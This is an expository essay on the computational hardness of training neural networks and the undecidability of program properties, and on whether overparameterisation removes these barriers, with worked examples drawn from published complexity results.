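# Intractable Training and Undecidable Properties in Machine Learning, and Whether Added Complexity Removes Them

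## Minimising a loss and deciding a property: the two problems

Machine learning produces programs without anyone writing them out by hand. An engineer picks a general form for the program, usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, collects examples of the desired behaviour, and runs a procedure that changes the numbers until the network's outputs come close to the examples. Two theorems from the theory of computation apply here. The first is that finding the best numbers is intractable in the worst case, meaning that no algorithm can do it in reasonable time on every instance, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe. The second is that no algorithm can answer every question about what an arbitrary program does, which matters to anyone who wants to check a program produced this way. Nobody seriously disputes the proofs, but people disagree about what the theorems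 imply for learning systems that grow larger, see more data, write out their working, run for longer or have more memory.

### A small network and its loss

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by *weights*, adds a constant (its *bias*) and applies a fixed *activation function* to the result. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max{0, z}. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, study about the plainest network there is, with a single row of ReLU units between the inputs and the outputs. These are the *hidden* units, and each output is just a weighted sum of them. With one input, two hidden units and one output, the whole network is the formula

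f(x) = v₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

and training may adjust six numbers. Suppose the data consist of three points: input 0 should give 1, input 1 should give 0, and input 2 should give 1. The *training loss* is a number that measures how badly the network fits these examples. Here it is the sum of the squared differences between output and target. Take w₁ = 1, b₁ = 0, v₁ = 1 for the first unit and w₂ = 1, b₂ = −1, v₂ = −1 for the second.

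| Input | Target | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The loss is 2. Setting w₁ = 1, b₁ = −1, w₂ = −1, b₂ = 1 and v₁ = v₂ = 1 instead gives outputs of 1, 0 and 1, and a loss of zero. In practice, people usually search for such settings with gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change to the weights that lowers the loss fastest. It trains networks with millions of units, but Bertschinger and colleagues point out that there is no general guarantee of how long it will take or how good the result will be.

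With only one hidden unit, no setting of the parameters brings the loss to zero. A single unit's output never changes direction as x grows, so it cannot go from high to low and back to high. Its lowest possible loss is 2/3, which it reaches by outputting 2/3 everywhere.

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, so theorists put a threshold on the quantity they want to minimise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the travelling salesman as an example, where "what is the shortest tour of these cities?" becomes "is there a tour no longer than this budget?" Similarly, the *training problem* is to decide whether, for a given network shape, data set and threshold γ, some weights and biases bring the training loss to γ or below. For the three points above and γ = 0, the answer is yes with two hidden units and no with one. With γ = 0.7,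 it is yes for both. Anyone who could compute the minimum loss could answer the yes-or-no question by comparing that minimum with γ, so if the yes-or-no question is hard, minimising the loss is hard too.

### Measuring difficulty

The difficulty of the training problem can't be judged from one instance, because someone may simply have memorised the answer. Theorists instead measure how the number of steps grows with the size of the instance, using the best algorithm that handles all instances and counting its slowest case at each size. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time` if that number stays below some fixed power of the size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the problems that have such an algorithm. The standard contrast is with exponential growth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity*, a modern computer can complete 17n steps in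 under a minute for inputs of size one billion, while a problem that needs 2ⁿ steps has instances of size one hundred that would take longer than a lifetime to solve. P only approximates the set of feasible problems, since n¹⁰⁰⁰ is also polynomial, but natural problems in P tend to have small exponents.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a long search to put together but is easy to check once finished. Subset Sum, a more precise example, is the problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to exactly a given target. Checking a proposed selection only requires adding up its numbers, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the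 worst case. Every problem in P is also in NP. Almost everyone believes the converse is false, which would mean P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

Theorists compare problems by *reduction*. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A: translate, then solve. So B is at least as hard as A. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, give a reduction short enough to read off the page. It starts from satisfiability (SAT), the question whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. The formula

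(p or not-q or r) and (not-p or not-r)

becomes a question about real numbers:

are there real p, q, r with (p = 1 or q = 0 or r = 1) and (p = 0 or r = 0)?

The two questions always have the same answer, and the translation is straightforward. Most published reductions are much longer because the target problem looks nothing like logic.

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* for the class if it also belongs to the class. SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, in 1971. Reductions can be chained, so a problem is NP-hard if SAT or another NP-hard problem reduces to it. The training problem was proved NP-hard this way. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for an NP-hard problem unless P = NP.

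The training problem may be outside NP. The evidence for a yes-answer would be the weights, which can be checked by running the network on the data, but weights are real numbers, and a real number may have no short written form. This is why ∃ℝ, the first of the larger classes below, comes up so often in work on neural networks.

| Class | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ∃ℝ | Problems that reduce to asking whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution |
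| #P | Counting problems: how many solutions an NP-type question has, as against whether it has any |
| NEXP | Problems whose yes-answers an algorithm can check in exponential time, from evidence that may itself be exponentially long |
| EXPSPACE | Problems that an algorithm can solve with exponential memory |
| RE | Problems whose yes-answers some program eventually confirms, though it may run forever when the answer is no |

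The position of ∃ℝ in this order is approximate. It contains NP and lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, but Schaefer and colleagues describe its relation to the classes just above NP as wide open, so nobody knows exactly how it compares with #P. (#P also consists of "how many" questions, not yes-or-no ones. A yes-or-no problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for counting.) The hardness claims also differ in how firmly they are established. Researchers believe that ∃ℝ is larger than NP but have not proved it, as with P ≠ NP. NEXP is provably larger than NP, so a NEXP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP.

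### Questions that no algorithm settles

Every problem in the classes listed above RE in the table is solvable in principle. A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the right yes-or-no answer, however long that takes, and *undecidable* otherwise. The training problem for ReLU networks is decidable because it is in ∃ℝ, as Bertschinger and colleagues show, and PSPACE contains ∃ℝ. It is difficult because of the amount of computation it requires.

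The halting problem is to determine, for any given program and input, whether the program eventually stops. The answer is sometimes obvious, but it can be very hard to find. For example, suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops when it finds one. For more than three centuries no mathematician could have said whether it stops, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem and so showed that it doesn't. In 1936 Alan Turing showed with a short argument that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no general method solves it for every program and input.

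1. Every program is a finite text, so one can put all programs in a numbered list M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on.
2. Suppose a program H decides halting. Given any two numbers i and n, H stops and correctly reports whether Mᵢ halts on input n.
3. Use H to build a new program D. On input n, D runs H to find out whether Mₙ halts on input n, its own number. If the report is "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If it is "does not halt", D stops.
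4. D is a program, so it appears somewhere in the list, say as M_d. Now run D on the input d. It halts exactly when H reports that it does not. H is wrong about this case, so H cannot exist.

Better hardware would not make H possible, because the Turing machine, the idealised computer in the proof, already has unlimited memory and time. The other general models of computation that mathematicians proposed in the 1930s turned out to compute exactly the same things. Half of the problem is still solvable: if a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does, so halting is in RE.

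Limiting the number of steps in a computation can turn an undecidable question into a decidable one, though answering it may still take a lot of computation. For example, one can decide whether a program halts within t steps by running it for t steps. For machines that may guess among several next moves, deciding whether some sequence of guesses leads to acceptance within t steps is NP-complete, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on complexity explains.

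Halting is a *semantic property*, meaning a property of what a program does rather than how its text looks. Deciding such properties is the second problem, and Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to nearly all of them. For a trained network, one such property is whether any input in a certain range produces a forbidden output. The two-unit network with zero loss never outputs more than 1 for inputs between 0 and 2, and a sketch of its graph is enough to prove it. That network also finishes after a fixed number of operations, which an arbitrary program may not do. How far undecidability applies to machine learning depends a good deal on whether a learned system is more like that network or an arbitrary program.

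### What a hardness theorem leaves open

All of these theorems concern the *worst case*. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, but we cannot tell from the theorem how common those instances are. Modern SAT solvers quickly settle many formulas with millions of variables, yet fail on certain families of quite small ones. Even for halting, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computability notes that compilers and model checkers can automatically analyse most programs that people actually write. *Average-case* difficulty is difficulty on instances drawn from a stated distribution, and a claim about it is only as relevant as that distribution. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove that if the activation function is a polynomial such as z², computing one chosen bit of the gradient, which gradient descent needs at every step, can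 be #P-hard. They warn against concluding that gradients are typically hard to compute in practice.

Exact solutions can also be much harder to find than approximate ones. Subset Sum is hard when the total must match the target exactly, but easy when it only has to match to a fixed number of digits. In neural network training, Bertschinger and colleagues construct data sets of whole numbers that a network can fit perfectly only with irrational weights. Some instance, for example, has no exact solution without √2, which no computer stores exactly. When Doron-Arad and Mossel allow only weights with a reasonably short binary form, as on real hardware, ReLU training drops from ∃ℝ-complete to NP-complete, a lower class but still intractable if P ≠ NP. Another relaxation is to tolerate a slightly higher loss, but Bertschinger and colleagues knew of no proof that this puts the problem in NP.

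A low loss on the given data is useful mainly as a means to good predictions on new data, but it does not guarantee them. The network in the small example computes ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x − 1). Replacing the second term with 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) leaves the outputs on the three data points at 1, 0 and 1, so the loss is still zero. At x = 3, though, the original network gives 2 and the altered one gives 3, and nothing in the training problem determines which is right. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats finding good weights and predicting well beyond the sample as separate theoretical questions, alongside the question of which functions a network can represent at all. Work on the hardness of training mostly addresses finding good weights. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, remark that none of the complexity papers deal with overfitting,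 where a network matches its data but predicts badly. Bertschinger and colleagues know of no direct implication from their own hardness result to the difficulty of learning.

### More complexity, and three views of it

"Added complexity" can mean several things. A designer can give the network more units until it is *overparameterised*, with more adjustable weights than it needs to fit the data exactly. If there are more hidden units than data points, and no input appears with two different targets, an exact fit always exists, so the answer to the training problem with γ = 0 is always yes. A designer can also supply more data, or have the system produce intermediate steps before its answer, as language models do in a chain of thought. The system can also apply the same network repeatedly to its own output, or have more memory to read and write.

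On one view, added complexity does not remove the barriers, because the theorems cover all instances and all programs, and a larger learning system is still a program. On another view it does, because nobody needs to train the small, tightly constrained networks that give the hard instances, or to check the arbitrary programs that the undecidable questions concern. A third view is that added complexity moves the difficulty elsewhere. In the example above, a second hidden unit made an impossible fit easy, but it also left the prediction at x = 3 undetermined. The best one-unit fit gives a single prediction there, 2/3, while two units can fit the data perfectly and predict either 2 or 3.

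## The case that training is intractable

The case for intractability rests on a series of proofs that began in the late 1980s. The early proofs depended on features that an engineer might hope to avoid, such as a network with unusual connections. Later proofs have eliminated the need for most of these features, one at a time.

In 1987 J. Stephen Judd proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given network can classify a given set of examples correctly, even if the network only has to get two-thirds of them right. His hard networks had irregular connections, and their hidden units grew in number with the inputs. Soon afterwards, Blum and Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that small, regular networks are also hard to train.

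### A network with three units

Their network has n inputs that are each 0 or 1, two hidden units that both receive every input, and one output unit. All three units are threshold units, meaning each outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds its threshold and −1 otherwise. The training problem is to decide whether some choice of weights and thresholds gives every training example its correct label, + or −.

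The reduction starts from *set splitting*, which was already known to be NP-complete. The problem is to divide a set into two parts so that no subset on a given list lies entirely inside either part. Blum and Rivest illustrate this with the elements s₁, s₂, s₃ and the subsets {s₁, s₂} and {s₂, s₃}. Putting s₁ and s₃ in one part and s₂ in the other solves it.

The splitting problem becomes training data for a network with one input per element. The all-zero example is labeled +. Each element becomes an example with a single 1, labeled −, and each subset becomes an example with 1s at its members, labeled +. Suppose for now that the output unit has to compute AND, so that it outputs +1 only when both hidden units do. A solution to the splitting problem then gives the weights directly. The first hidden unit has weight −1 for each element of the first part and weight n for every other element.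 The second hidden unit does the same for the second part, and both thresholds are −½. Here n = 3, so the weights are (−1, 3, −1) and (3, −1, 3).

| Input | Label | First hidden sum | Second hidden sum | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | + | 0 | 0 | + |
| 1, 0, 0 | − | −1 | 3 | − |
| 0, 1, 0 | − | 3 | −1 | − |
| 0, 0, 1 | − | −1 | 3 | − |
| 1, 1, 0 | + | 2 | 2 | + |
| 0, 1, 1 | + | 2 | 2 | + |

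The reduction must also work in the other direction, so any weights that fit the data must give a valid split. Each example labelled − makes at least one hidden unit output −1, so its element goes in that unit's part. Suppose both members of {s₁, s₂} are in the first part. The first unit's sum is then at or below its threshold for s₁ alone and for s₂ alone. That threshold is negative, because the sum for the all-zero input is 0 and must exceed it. Adding two numbers that are at or below a negative threshold gives a number below it, so the unit outputs −1 on (1, 1, 0), which is labelled +. This contradicts the assumption that the weights fit. If we add {s₁, s₃} as a subset, no two elements can share a part, but with three elements and two parts, two of them must. No split exists, so no weights fit the data.

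The output unit can in fact compute functions other than AND. Blum and Rivest deal with this by adding three more inputs and six more examples. On the new inputs, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are labeled +, while (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) are labeled −. The two + examples have the same midpoint as (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and a flat boundary can't have one pair on each side if both pairs share a midpoint. So a single hidden unit can't separate the + examples from the − examples. The same argument, applied to pairs that include the all-zero example, rules out OR.

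A fast training algorithm for this network would therefore solve set splitting fast, and P would equal NP. Blum and Rivest report that the problem stays NP-complete if the hidden weights may only be +1 or −1. It also stays NP-complete with many more hidden units, such as n², as long as the output unit has to compute AND. Training is at least as hard for algorithms that receive the examples one at a time, as backpropagation can.

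Blum and Rivest's theorem shows that a particular network is hard to train. They did not conclude that the data themselves are hard, and choosing another network or another encoding of the inputs may help a great deal. For example, training is also NP-complete when the output unit computes XOR (+1 when exactly one hidden unit outputs +1) and inputs may take three values. But a single threshold unit can classify any binary data that such a network can, if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. A single unit is enough because XOR depends only on the sign of the product of two linear expressions, which expands into a weighted sum of inputs and pairwise products.

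Threshold units also jump from −1 to +1, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Blum and Rivest left open whether smoother units are easier to train. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, proved hardness for a three-node network with a particular continuous activation. Other researchers have since proved that training even a single sigmoid unit (whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1) or a single ReLU is NP-hard, according to the survey of earlier results in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*.

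### Weights as real numbers

*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* goes beyond NP-hardness and proves exactly how hard training is. The half of the proof showing that training belongs to ∃ℝ is short. An idealised machine that does exact arithmetic on real numbers can quickly check a proposed list of weights, and ∃ℝ consists of exactly the problems that allow this kind of check.

The other half turns equations into training data. Two kinds of equation are enough, x + y = z and x·y = 1, because together they can express multiplication. For instance, 1/x − 1/(x+1) equals 1/(x² + x), so inverting that difference and subtracting x gives x², and squares give products through xy = ½((x+y)² − x² − y²). The network has one hidden layer, whose units pass on their weighted sums. Its output is a sum over paths, where each path contributes its input multiplied by the two weights along it. If a path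 has weights y and z, an example with input 1 and target 1 gives y·z = 1. If two paths meet at one output, with x and y as their first weights and 1 as their second, an example with both inputs at 1 and a target of 0 gives x + y = 0. Adding a third path gives a three-term sum.

The equations x + x = y and x·y = 1 together give 2x² = 1, so x is 1/√2 or −1/√2, and no rational weights fit the corresponding data exactly. The full construction needs only three outputs, data made of zeros and ones, and a loss threshold of zero.

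An NP-complete problem has a finite list of candidate answers that a computer could in principle check one by one, though real solvers do much better than that. A problem about real numbers has no such list. The same paper gives the example of finding the smallest square that holds eleven unit squares without overlap. A formula of modest size can express whether a given square is large enough, yet mathematicians only know that the smallest side length lies between about 3.788 and 3.878. The paper offers ∃ℝ-completeness as a reason why backpropagation beats SAT solvers and similar tools at training networks. That seems about half right, because ∃ℝ-completeness gives a good reason why the other tools do badly, but nothing in the proof shows that gradient descent should do well. ∃ℝ-completeness doesn't rule out good heuristics either. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that the art gallery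 problem (placing guards so that they see a whole polygon) is ∃ℝ-complete, and custom heuristics solve it well in practice.

A more serious objection is that the proof depends on choosing which units to connect. The same instances would be easy if every input fed every hidden unit and every hidden unit fed every output, because training a network of pass-through units would then amount to factorising a matrix. Bertschinger and colleagues removed this weakness by constructing hard instances for fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs. These instances have a target loss of zero and only 13 different labels, where a label is the pair of target outputs for an example.

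The proof encodes each variable in the shape of the function the network computes. Without control over the wiring, storing a number in an individual weight would be difficult because many different weight settings compute the same function. With one input, the graph of a ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces, with at most one bend per hidden unit. Suitable data points fix the whole graph except for one piece, which can still tilt, and its slope represents the value of a variable. With two inputs, the tilting piece becomes a stripe across the plane. Where two stripes cross, the output is the sum of their contributions, so a data point at the crossing imposes a linear equation on the two slopes.

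Encoding the inversion constraint, x·y = 1, requires the second output. Both outputs use the same hidden units, so their bends come from one shared set. In the inversion gadget, each output needs four bends but the network has only five in total, so the outputs must share three. This forces the two slopes to satisfy a nonlinear equation that encodes the constraint.

With only one output, the problem is in NP. The incoming weights can absorb the size of each outgoing weight, since 2·ReLU(z) = ReLU(2z), leaving only its sign to choose. Given a guess of the signs and of which examples activate each unit, the output is linear in the remaining unknowns. A second output gives each hidden unit a second outgoing weight that the incoming weights can't also absorb, so products of unknowns remain.

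Assuming gentle slopes, as several positive results about ReLU networks do, doesn't remove the hardness, because any hard instance that has an exact fit has one with gentle slopes. The hard instances do need at least about as many data points as hidden units, since a wide enough network can fit any consistent data.

### Few inputs or few units

DasGupta and colleagues had also observed that their training problem takes only polynomial time if the number of inputs is constant. That result concerned a fixed network and did not cover the case where the data have few dimensions but the network may grow. Froese and Hertrich (2024), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output is NP-hard even when the data are points in a plane and the target loss is zero.

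Their reduction starts from a logic puzzle. Given a list of clauses with three variables each, the task is to make exactly one variable true in every clause. The basic building block is a *levee*, a function that is zero except along a straight strip, where it rises to 1. Four ReLUs make one. If t measures the position across the strip, the formula is

ReLU(t + 2) − ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(t − 2)

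which climbs from 0 to 1 between t = −2 and t = −1, stays at 1 until t = 1 and is back at 0 by t = 2. A cluster of data points fixes the centre of each levee and leaves it a short list of possible directions. Each variable gets a levee with two directions, meaning true and false. Each clause gets a levee with three directions, one for each variable that could be its true one.

These choices must also be consistent. For every variable in every clause, Froese and Hertrich add a data point with a target of 1 where the clause's direction for that variable crosses the variable's "false" direction. Two levees there would give 2 and none would give 0, so exactly one must pass over the point. The variable must therefore be true if the clause picks it and false otherwise. In one of their examples, with five variables and the clauses (v₃, v₄, v₅), (v₂, v₃, v₄) and (v₁, v₂, v₅), the network needs eight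 levees, or 32 ReLUs, and making v₁ and v₃ true gives a solution.

This, together with earlier results that Froese and Hertrich collect, gives a fairly complete picture for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and one output. Here n is the number of data points, d the number of inputs and k the number of hidden units, with k smaller than n.

| Inputs d | Hidden units k | Target loss | Difficulty |
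|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 1 | zero | polynomial time |
| unlimited | 1 | above zero | NP-hard |
| unlimited | any fixed number from 2 up | zero | NP-hard |
| 2 | unlimited | zero | NP-hard |
| fixed | fixed | any | polynomial time for convex losses, with n raised to about the power dk |

The exponent in the last row grows quickly with d. Froese and Hertrich show that even with four ReLUs and zero loss, the exponent on n must grow at least in proportion to d, assuming the exponential time hypothesis (roughly, that SAT with three-variable clauses needs exponential time). An algorithm with such an exponent is useless for images with thousands of pixels.

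They did find one easier case. If the network has to compute a convex function, whose graph only bends upwards, and the target loss is zero, their algorithm's running time grows exponentially in k²d but only polynomially in the size of the data. This is an improvement when there are few inputs and few units, but it requires the data to lie exactly on a convex function. If the target loss is above zero, as it would be for noisy measurements, the exponent on n must again grow with d, even for a single ReLU.

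### Training that no algorithm can decide

Replacing ReLU with another activation function can make training harder. In *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*, Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2024) proved that training with an activation function f is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities that may also contain f has a real solution. If f is the sine function, training is undecidable.

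1. The only number y between 4 and 7 with sin(y) = 0 is 2π, so the equations can pin down 2π.
2. The numbers x ≥ 0 with sin(2πx) = 0 are exactly 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the equations can force a real variable to be a whole number.
3. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. An algorithm for training sine networks would do just that.

Hankala and colleagues show that training with the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a classic activation function, is decidable if and only if there is an algorithm for deciding statements about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and exponentiation. Alfred Tarski asked whether such an algorithm exists, and nobody knows. It is therefore also unknown whether exact training with the sigmoid is possible even in principle.

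These networks are again specially built. Some units pass on their weighted sum unchanged, some weights stay fixed at 1, and it is open whether the result holds for fully connected networks in which training may adjust everything. The undecidability also depends on asking about an exact threshold. If the loss must instead be strictly below the threshold, then whenever suitable weights exist, some rational ones do too, and a program that tries all rational weights will eventually confirm that they exist. Hankala and colleagues suggest that their theorem explains why sine networks were hard to train in simulations. The connection seems weak, since the simulations involved searching for good weights and the theorem is about whether exact ones exist.

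### Weights that a computer can store

All the ∃ℝ and undecidability results assume exact real numbers, but hardware works with 32 bits per number or fewer. Doron-Arad and Mossel limit the weights to binary representations whose total length is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the instance. ReLU training is still NP-complete under this limit, at any depth.

For deep networks with polynomial activations, limiting the length of the weights does not bring the training problem down to NP. With the activation z², feeding 2 through a chain of units gives 4, 16, 256 and so on, and after 40 layers the number has more than a trillion binary digits, although every weight is 1. A ReLU layer adds only a limited number of digits. Squaring also gives multiplication, by the same identity as before, so a deep network with this activation can carry out any sequence of additions, subtractions and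 multiplications. Deciding whether a chosen binary digit of the final result is 1 was already known to be #P-hard. Doron-Arad and Mossel add training examples that force the weights to run the intended calculation, plus one example that the network fits only if the chosen digit is 1. They extend the result to every polynomial activation of degree two or more with rational coefficients. Keeping all intermediate values below a constant doesn't remove the difficulty, because the long strings of digits then appear after the binary point.

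The main weakness of Doron-Arad and Mossel's #P-hardness result is its loss function, which depends on a single binary digit of the network's output. A computer can evaluate this loss quickly, but it isn't a standard training loss, and they say that standard losses such as squared error can't isolate a digit. With the ordinary hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y·x} for output x and label y, they get a weaker result based on the sign of the output. The hardness of finding that sign depends on an unproved conjecture about polynomials. Their main construction also needs many inputs and outputs. If every unit rounds its output to a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does, training is NP-complete again. The half of their paper on ReLU networks has a milder conclusion but probably matters more in practice.

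Engineers often go further and restrict each weight to a short list of allowed values, which saves memory and energy. A computer could then try every combination, so the training problem is decidable, but Doron-Arad (2025), in *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely*, shows that it is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single training example. The hardness can be seen from Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a target. The network gets an input of 1 and has one hidden unit for each number on the list. Each unit's incoming weight can be either 0 or its number, all outgoing weights are 1, all biases are 0, and the units pass on their sums unchanged. With real weights this task would be trivial, but with the restricted weights the network can reach zero loss exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target.

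Doron-Arad also proves NP-hardness for a single hidden unit. For deep networks with weights of only −1, 0 and 1, his hardness result goes beyond NP, but it depends on the same conjecture, a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, and unusual activations that multiply and divide. With restricted weights, having more hidden units than data points no longer guarantees an exact fit. However, his proofs use lists of allowed values chosen to be awkward, while engineers choose convenient ones, so he draws no direct conclusion about the methods used in practice.

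### Settling for a nearly minimal loss

Hardly anyone who trains a network needs the exact minimum, so the most useful question is how hard approximate minimisation is, and it has been only partly answered. Some relaxations don't help. Raising the target loss above zero does not make the problem easier in general, because one can add examples that contradict each other. For instance, two copies of the same input with targets 0 and 2 add at least 2 to the squared error whatever the weights are, so reaching a total loss of 2 still requires fitting the original examples exactly.

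Accepting a loss within some factor of the minimum doesn't make training tractable either. Many of the hard instances have a target loss of zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so an algorithm with such a guarantee would have to find an exact fit whenever one exists. Froese and Hertrich note that this rules out every multiplicative guarantee for planar data, and for four ReLUs when the input dimension may grow.

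An additive guarantee, meaning a loss at most some small ε above the minimum, is closer to what engineers want. Froese and Hertrich report that Goel and colleagues proved hardness results of this kind for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Froese and Hertrich expect their own reductions to extend to additive approximation but have not shown it, so how its difficulty depends on the number of inputs and units remains open. The difficulty of additive approximation was also open for the specially wired networks in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*. Doron-Arad and Mossel cover a version of the problem for polynomial activations. They show that training stays #P-hard even when the minimum loss is promised to be either at most a or at least b, for any fixed whole numbers a < b, though again only with the loss that reads off a digit.

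Bertschinger and colleagues describe a method by Bienstock, Muñoz and Pokutta that rounds the weights and uses linear programs to train any architecture to near-optimality. The size of these programs grows linearly with the amount of data but exponentially with the size of the network.

Blum and Rivest also gave evidence that training remains hard when the network is allowed a few more hidden units than the smallest number that fits the data. They related the task of closely approximating that smallest number to other approximation problems that researchers believe are difficult. Their evidence covers only networks close to the minimum size, not networks wide enough to fit any consistent data.

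## The case that larger networks make training easy

In most of the hard instances in the previous section, the network must fit the data with fewer hidden units than there are data points. In practice, an engineer can add more units. With enough of them, anyone can write down an exact fit directly, and gradient descent usually finds one too, although it is harder to explain why.

### One hidden unit per data point

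Take the data points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 1), where the first number is the input and the second is the target. This network fits all four:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

The numbers come from fitting the points from left to right. The first unit is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, as required. At x = 2 it is 2, but the second unit, which starts at x = 1, contributes −2, so the output is 0. At x = 3 the first two units give 3 − 4 = −1, and the third adds 2, so the output is 1. Each new unit is zero at every earlier point, so adding it doesn't change the outputs already fitted. Four points need only three units here because the first target is 0. If it weren't, one more unit with its bend to the left of the first point could produce it.

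Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, extended this construction to data with any number of inputs. They project the data onto a line by choosing a direction a and replacing each data point x with the number t = a·x, then fit the targets as a function of t. This works as long as no two data points have the same t. Two points share a t only if a is perpendicular to the difference between them, and there are finitely many pairs, so almost any direction works.

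For example, XOR assigns the targets 0, 1, 1 and 0 to the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), respectively. The projection t = x₁ + 2x₂ maps these points, in the same order, to 0, 1, 2 and 3. The function ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2) then equals the target at each point.

For n data points with d inputs, the construction uses 2n + d weights, of which d set the direction, n set the positions of the bends and n are the outgoing weights. Finding them only requires sorting the points and solving for one outgoing weight at a time. On CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, Zhang and colleagues used 2,352 inputs per image, so 102,352 weights would be enough to fit any labels. The largest network they trained on it had about 1.7 million weights.

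None of this contradicts the NP-hardness results, because the training problem fixes the network in advance, and in the hard instances that network is too small to fit every possible labelling. In Blum and Rivest's reduction, a network with two hidden units can fit the data if and only if a certain set has a valid split. A network with one hidden unit per example can fit the same data whether or not a split exists, so training it doesn't solve the splitting problem.

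### Fitting random labels

In practice, engineers train networks with gradient descent rather than this construction, and the existence of a perfect fit doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find one. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it could without any help from patterns in the labels. They gave every CIFAR10 training image a random label from the ten classes and trained several standard networks on the relabeled images without changing the training settings. The table compares these runs with runs on the true labels, all without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping.

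| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on the test images, so the networks trained on random labels learned nothing that carried over to those images. Yet they fit their training data almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, again without tuning.

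Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with random noise, and the networks still fit the training data. The loss began to fall sooner on noise than on real images with random labels. They suggest this is because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object. At least one network, the small AlexNet, did not converge on random labels when they turned weight decay on.

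These experiments are a decade old, but they are still a starting point for theory, as in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026). They are good evidence that simple patterns in real labels are not what makes training easy. They are weaker evidence about the worst case, because random labels on ordinary photographs are a kind of average case, and even the smallest network in the table had about 24 weights per image. The experiments didn't test a network with barely enough units on an instance designed to be hard.

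### Why very wide networks converge

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent brings the squared error to zero if a ReLU network with one hidden layer is wide enough. Each of the network's m hidden units has random initial incoming weights, which gradient descent adjusts, and a fixed outgoing weight of 1/√m or −1/√m. Every input has length 1. The proof follows the network's predictions on the n training examples instead of its weights, which avoids having to analyze the complicated shape of the loss.

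1. When gradient descent reduces the error on example j, it also changes the prediction on example i. The size of this effect is H_ij, which equals x_i·x_j (a measure of how similar the two inputs are) times the fraction of hidden units that are active on both. A unit is active on an input if its weighted sum there is not negative.
2. The numbers H_ij form a matrix. Its smallest eigenvalue is the slowest rate at which any combination of errors shrinks. If that eigenvalue stays above some positive number, the total squared error falls exponentially towards zero.
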